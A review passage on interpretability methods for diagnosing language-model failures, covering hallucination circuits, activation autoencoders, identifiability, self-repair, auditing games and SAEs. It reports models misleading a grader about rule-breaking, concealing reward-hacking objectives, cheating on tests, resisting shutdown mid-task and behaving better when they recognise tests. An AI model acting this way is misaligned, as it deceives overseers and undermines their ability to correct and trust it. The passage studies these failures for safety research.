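In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. Models learn to guess in their initial training, which rewards plausible continuations of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, although the name was unfamiliar. When a user posed this as a question, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a record of him. The researchers looked for the circuit that prevented a guess in response to the question.

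The model had a group of "can't answer" features that received input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so refusal seemed to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this default. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

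The researchers tested this account by changing the features:

- In the Batkin question, they strengthened the "known answer" features. The model stopped apologising and named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.
- In the Jordan question, they weakened the same features. The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Also in the Jordan question, they activated the "unknown name" features. This did not produce a refusal, contrary to what the account would suggest.

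They then studied a hallucination they had not induced. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing those features strongly enough in the Karpathy question made the model refuse, and activating them in the Batson question made it invent a paper. The error seems to have happened because the familiar name activated "known answer" features, which turned off the default refusal and left the model to make a reasonable guess.

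These experiments are good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. A graph also normally shows only active features, whereas this hallucination depended on refusal features that were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues identified these features by comparing questions about known and unknown people, so an analyst with only the Karpathy answer might not have known what was missing.

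Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, several groups have re-implemented the method for small open models, so others can try it.

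### Translating activations into words

Graphs and features take time to interpret, and Anthropic has since developed a method that produces readable text directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a short text about it. The "reconstructor", which keeps only the model's earlier layers, is trained to rebuild the activation from that text.

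Training begins with a warm start. Another Claude model summarises passages of text, and the two copies learn to turn activations from those passages into the summaries and back. Without this stage, the verbaliser writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then gives the verbaliser the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, while the reconstructor learns to make the same error smaller. A further penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its initial style. The finished pairs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% after the warm start.

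Anthropic used the method to examine failures in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. The user's message mentioned vodka, but replacing the word with "champagne" made no difference. The same pattern appeared in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

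Another failure occurred when the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question. Some of the texts mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

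The method also pointed to possible deception by Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The verbaliser described this line as a way to mislead the grader, an idea that did not appear in the model's written output. This description suggests a motive, but confirming it would require a separate test.

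### Checking the translations

The simplest check is to compare what the verbaliser writes with the text that the model was reading. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did this for the four open-model versions that Anthropic released. The source contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. Even so, a second model that saw only the verbaliser's texts answered questions about the source with 79–86% accuracy. The 76–93% range probably overstates how many claims are false, because a claim about what the model expects next can be true of the activation even if the source does not support it.

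Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In one example from Lek and colleagues, the source gave a singer's real name, and the verbaliser correctly indicated that a real name was given but invented several different ones. Such details may help the reconstructor even though they would mislead a reader. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models.

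Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes over specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They also found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, which is evidence against a hidden code between the two copies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses claims one at a time and uses an independent reconstructor that could not have adapted to a particular verbaliser's habits.

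Researchers can also run a causal test by editing the verbaliser's text, passing the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steering the model with the difference between the two activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but stated elsewhere that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts and steered with the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. In a test on rhyming, a similar edit worked only about half the time.

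Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the autoencoders' texts with a short final stage of training that rewarded accurate ones. Applying the reward throughout training made the texts vague. They also tested whether the method could be used to detect when a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Performance on this test did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and their other changes to the method did not help. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. In support, they cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

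## When are these explanations wrong, or one of many that fit?

Patching and steering can show that an explanation fits what a network does, but another explanation may fit just as well. An explanation is identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed to use. This matters for diagnosis because two explanations of the same failure may lead to different repairs.

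### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. You can compute XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either.

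The researchers looked for explanations from both ends:

- **From the network to an algorithm.** They listed every circuit that remained after deleting some of the neurons and connections, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical operations that were consistent with the activations. On average, a circuit had 536 such labellings.
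- **From an algorithm to the network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. To pass, a match had to predict the output correctly every time the researchers copied activations from one run into another. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between them.

Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another. They repeated the experiment with other random starting weights, logic functions and network sizes. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

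XOR is an extreme case because its only four possible inputs provide little evidence for choosing between explanations. When a network had to learn several logic functions at once, fewer explanations fit, though there was no clear further drop after four functions. The varied behaviour of a language model might rule out many more. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

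### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of an untrained BERT model to predict whether film reviews were positive, and did better than chance. The paper compares this problem to one in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that seemed related to emotion. Their analysis, a common one at the time, ran many tests without correcting for their number.

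The paper recommends testing every finding against a null model, such as a copy of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe scores 75% on a trained network, where guessing would score 50%. If it scores 72% on random copies, training accounts for only 3 of the 25 points above chance, and the rest probably come from the words in the input. This check can show that an explanation would fit almost any network, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit only the trained one.

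In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe a sample of the SAE features, then measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as accurately.

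One possible reason is that random weights preserve some of the structure of text. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

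Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE's dictionary, its set of feature directions. In one baseline, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In a looser one, each direction could move during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They used four common tests:

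- **Reconstruction.** A fully trained SAE accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, the looser baseline for 79%, and fixed random directions for 58%.
- **Readability.** Descriptions of features predicted when they were active with 90% accuracy for a trained SAE and 88% for the looser baseline.
- **Concept detection.** A classifier that used only the best single feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, was 70% accurate with both trained and fixed random directions.
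- **Editing.** This test tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and leave the others alone. Trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74 and fixed random directions 0.57–0.62. The looser baseline matched or beat the trained SAEs.

Fixed random directions did much worse at reconstruction and editing, so learning the directions does help. The closest matches mostly came from the looser baseline, which is only partly random because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets training set up to 36% of each direction's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

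Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for diagnosis, because it shows that an SAE can miss rare features, and a rare failure may depend on one of them. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent.

These studies undermine average scores as evidence that a dictionary's features are real parts of the model's computation. They don't refute findings about individual features that researchers have tested by steering, such as OpenAI's toxic persona feature. That finding would be stronger if researchers picked the best of a thousand features from a random dictionary in the same way and showed that it didn't work as well.

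### When removing a part changes nothing

Components of a network can be redundant, as cues in an input can, and one may become active only when another is missing. Suppose three attention heads can affect the score for the right answer. Head A adds 1. Head B comes later and adds 1 only if A has added nothing. Head C always adds 0.

| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | C writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
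| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | – | 1 | – | 1 |

A test that removes one head at a time would call all three irrelevant. To distinguish B from C, a researcher has to remove A first and then see what else matters. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method, which in simplified form gives each component u the score

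growth(u) = (effect of removing u once A is gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

Here B scores 1 − 0 = 1 and C scores 0. They also proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement that examines one component at a time in the intact model.

The best-known real case is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy that name to the output, yet removing all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. Gong and colleagues' method identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started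 by removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, with about as much disturbance to the model, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the method was not simply responding to damage.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it after removing whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text:

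self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They find this partly reassuring for circuit analysis, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial repair, although borderline ones may be misclassified.

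Some self-repair involves no backup. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation, which can amplify the remaining signals when one disappears. In GPT-2's name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair to two heads that normally suppress copied names, and do so less when there is less to suppress. Not every circuit has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuits for animacy (roughly, whether something is a living being) from four models and found almost nothing that could replace them. The search could have missed a backup spread across many components.

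Patching in both directions helps when two redundant heads are active at the same time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that copying corrupted activations into clean runs tends to miss such pairs, and that also copying clean activations into corrupted runs gave more complete circuits. But this second test would still miss head B in the example above, because B writes 0 in the clean run, so there is nothing useful to copy.

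### Patches that create a new pathway

Self-repair can hide a component that matters. Patching a single direction in a layer's activations can also make the network appear to use something it ignores, especially if researchers found that direction by searching for one that changes the output as they wanted.

Suppose a layer has two activations, (d, r). The value of d is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The value of r is always 0, but later layers would output whatever it contained. The model's output is therefore 0 for every statement. A researcher now patches a true statement's activations, (1, 0), into a false statement's, (−1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two differ by √2 along v, so the patched activations are

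(−1, 0) + √2 v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, as if the patch had made the model represent the statement as true. But in ordinary runs, d never affects the output, and r never carries information about whether the statement is true.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They found an example in a GPT-2 small MLP layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the name task. The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit may activate a dormant pathway instead of altering the one the model normally uses.

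To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that later weights ignore and check whether the patch loses most of its effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that this test can reject a genuine finding. They used a toy network from the original paper, with hidden activations (x, 0, x) and the output

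y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal, as both groups agree. If x = 1 and a researcher patches in h₃ from a run with x = 5, the output correctly becomes 5. But the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), includes a part that the output weights cancel out, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of just 1.8, so h₃ would count as an illusion under this test.

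Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP directions in GPT-2 produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time. In an experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. The two groups agree that GPT-2 holds the relevant information for the name task in the residual stream, where both found a direction that worked much better. Patching that direction produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time in Wu and colleagues' replication.

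The remaining disagreement is partly about purpose. Wu and colleagues regard a dormant pathway, one that is inactive in ordinary runs, as an interesting fact about the network, and someone who only wants to steer the model can use it. But such a pathway can't have caused a failure in an ordinary run, so finding it isn't enough to diagnose one.

### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

Even a correct diagnosis may apply to only one training run, because the random starting weights and the order of the examples can affect which mechanism a network learns. For instance, both of these small networks compute XOR perfectly:

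- Network 1: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Network 2: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Removing the first ReLU unit makes network 1 wrong only for the input (1, 0), but makes network 2 wrong for every input except (0, 0). The networks also disagree on inputs outside the training data, such as (2, 0), for which network 1 outputs 2 and network 2 outputs 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem underspecification, and cites work by D'Amour and colleagues on models that fit the training data equally well but may not generalise in the same way. A developer who diagnoses a fault and then retrains the model therefore has to check the diagnosis again.

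Interpretability tools vary in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data learn different features. An analyst who trains a second SAE on the same language model may not find the feature that explained the failure the first time.

### What researchers can do about it

One safeguard is to test an explanation on inputs and interventions that were not used to find it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for five language models and six tasks. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and tested them on 200 others. For most tasks, removing a circuit made of attention heads and MLPs did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition.

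A tougher test, however, compared removing a task's own circuit with removing another task's circuit. With one of the two discovery methods, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. The circuits contained parts that the models needed, but these parts were mostly the same for every task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

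Agreement between methods is also useful evidence, especially if the methods are likely to fail in different ways. For example, when Anthropic's researchers studied why a model had ignored its calculator, they checked the verbaliser's account against an attribution graph. But methods can disagree. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas one of the methods produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

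Some researchers see such problems as a reason to design models that are transparent from the start. A more modest reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports it. An explanation can serve as a simplified model of the network if researchers state which questions it is meant to answer and how often it gets them wrong. If two explanations disagree about what a neuron computes but agree that removing it will stop a failure, an engineer can remove it without choosing between them.

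A partial explanation can also be enough to direct a search. When Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, the verbaliser's texts only had to lead Anthropic's researchers to the training data, where they could see the faulty examples themselves. Deciding whether to trust a model on untested inputs is harder, because explanations that agree on every test so far can imply opposite behaviour on those inputs.

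## How well do the methods explain failures in realistic use?

Researchers found most of the circuits described so far using short prompts that they could edit one word at a time. The methods have done less well in ordinary use, where a model may work through long inputs that change at every step and the person investigating a failure may not know what kind of fault to look for.

### A web agent that invents page elements

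Web agents sometimes try to use buttons or search boxes that the page doesn't offer. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it tasks on live websites. At each step, it had to choose from a list of the actions available on the current page, and they counted anything else as a hallucination. In one task, finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the agent could have clicked a link labelled "Shop", but it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

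Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were hallucinations. Many involved elements called "Search", "Find" or "Explore", so the agent seems to have settled on a plan that would suit many websites but not the one it was using.

A linear probe could often predict the error in advance. At the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, a probe on layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.80 on episodes left out of its training. The researchers also used probes for steering. They took the direction v that a probe associated with valid actions, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

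h̃ = h + αv

This worked best at layer 17, at the point where the agent begins to specify the page element:

| Strength α | Hallucinations that became valid | Valid actions that became hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The 85% figure counts any action on the list as valid, whether or not it helped with the task. Judging from the percentages, the researchers also seem to have tested only about 41 hallucinations, and they steered the agent after it had started writing. When they steered at the end of the prompt, where the early-warning probe worked, they fixed at most 41.5% of hallucinations and broke 10.8% of valid actions.

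The effect of steering also depended on the prompt's format. The original prompts listed the actions in JSON. When the researchers switched to a numbered list, the same steering at the same strength fixed only 58.1% of hallucinations. The steering direction apparently reflected the format as well as the error.

### Assumptions that failed

Circuit methods usually assume that the same few components are responsible for a failure in every case. Earlier work on hallucination pointed to MLPs whose output outweighed that of the attention heads, and reduced the problem by weakening the MLPs and strengthening the heads. Aghzal and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of these changes on the web agent. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions.

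Disturbing one component at a time could make a valid action invalid, but the agent then tended to produce garbled code rather than the plausible request for a search box seen in the original failure.

The researchers had more success finding which part of the prompt mattered. They took cases in which the agent wrote "Search" and added random noise to the activations for one part of the prompt. Noise in the task description left the average probability of "Search" at 0.67, but noise in the action list cut it to 0.33. Restoring the clean activations for the list raised the probability by up to 0.36. However, this did not show what about the list caused the agent's mistake. The relevant input also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its record of past actions even when the list was corrupted.

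Activation patching also relies on a stable baseline, like the correctly spelled "Dallas" prompt. A web agent's good and bad decisions come from different pages, tasks and histories, so Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen and running the step again. This led to a hallucination only 38% of the time. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action in just 28% of pairs and had often reached quite different pages, so activations from one run no longer had a clear counterpart in the other.

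A ready-made SAE did not help either. The features that differed most between valid and hallucinated actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error, perhaps because the SAE was trained on ordinary text rather than on data from agents performing tasks.

This is one type of error in one small model, and larger agents may make the decision differently. The lack of a stable baseline is probably a more general problem, because any agent's actions affect what it sees next.

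### Searching for a hidden flaw

Aghzal and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which failure they were investigating. In an auditing game, by contrast, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that tools that read activations clearly helped with this model. But four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the objective.

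Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

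The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful addition, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Internal methods had much smaller effects. These were SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that reads next-word predictions from a middle layer, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The table shows the average effect of adding one of these internal methods to ordinary chat.

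| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitating answers without confessions | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating answers without confessions | Less than 1 point |
| Invented documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

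Internal methods made a large difference in some cases. For example, one model had learned from documents to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 attempts without internal methods, when a helper model wrote varied opening words for the target model's answers.

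None of the tools let the investigator search the training data, so the benchmark can't show how much a search would have helped. Some did recover traces of the data from the model itself. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it, whereas none of the internal methods helped.

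Sometimes a tool produced a good clue and the investigator, Haiku 4.5, missed it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because they often confessed to faults they didn't have. A more capable investigator might handle such evidence better.

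For simpler models, queries can be enough to find most planted flaws. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted a flaw in 24 of them. Some of these underestimated the risk for a group of patients, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. GPT-6 Astra, which had access only to the models' predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. In a separate test on two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the weights hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what they computed, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs with the weights and 94.7% without.

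However, GPT-6 Astra's prompt specified the three kinds of problem to look for, and a short program written for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance, usually because the effect was real but small. But GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful attempts.

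### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make internal methods look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour often leaves a concept active that appears nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

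To test the methods on natural behaviours, they ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI agent investigate surprising answers by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that picks a random number:

floor(random × max) + min

With max = 10 and min = 2, this gives whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, in one case as 2 to 9. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

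Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, none of these tools improved its predictions. The differences in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But where an edit had changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts described that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

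In another test, Karvonen and colleagues described Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. Anthropic had already found the cause with help from a natural language autoencoder. Opus 4.1 included it among its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. An investigator might therefore have thought of the cause without looking inside the model, but would still have had to choose between the guesses.

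The comparison did not cover patching or steering, because changing the model during a run would have come close to performing the experiment whose result Opus 4.8 had to predict. It also covered only behaviours that could be explained by changing the prompt. Internal methods are most needed where changing the prompt can't provide an explanation, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones.

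### When changing the prompt is enough

In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism when told that they were about to be shut down in the middle of a task. This seemed more alarming than a misread function. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out why the models did this.

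The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request a series of maths problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. After its third request, a message warned that the next one would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

- With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied 7% of the time. In the other runs it often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown program, so most of the remaining 93% need not have been sabotage.
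- When the prompt said that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must comply, compliance rose to 84%.
- When the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others, compliance reached 100%. It stayed there even when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced.
- When the shutdown message arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, it also complied every time, without the clearer instructions.

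The researchers got the idea for the clearer prompt by reading the model's written reasoning. In the runs where the model failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. The researchers concluded that the instructions had not made clear to the model which goal came first. They did not analyse any activations.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the new wording, but Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording did not completely remove the resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, also found that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

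In the online discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one critic rejected ambiguity as the explanation and argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. According to the critic, a clear order merely outweighed that reasoning, which could return in situations that no prompt had anticipated. One of the researchers replied that a wish to complete the task explained all the results, so the experiment gave no evidence of a general drive to survive. Both accounts fit the data, but they lead to different predictions about other situations, where a developer may not have thought to write the clarifying sentence.

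### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The same team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs. In a report on that work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, which can pick up accidental patterns.

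They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including new jailbreaks. Some prompts, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters, only looked harmful. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information.

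The SAEs did expose a fault in the data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections with different formatting, such as how often they ended with brackets, and a detector could have relied on those differences. The researchers corrected this before comparing the methods, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods revealed such problems about as well. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs promising for exploring mysterious failures, but they made research on improving them a lower priority.

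### Usefulness or full understanding

Experience with SAEs contributed to a broader change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalled that it spent the first half of 2024 improving its SAEs' scores for reconstructing activations but learned little. It made faster progress once it asked what SAEs could do. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

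Nanda's team now wants researchers to judge interpretability by concrete tasks that stand in for a larger goal, and to try the simplest method first. The best argument for this is that researchers easily fool themselves, and a task with a measurable result can reveal their mistakes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, partly because it could recognise them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to steer it away from recognising that it was being tested. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had only a limited understanding of the model's internals, and SAEs did not give a better result.

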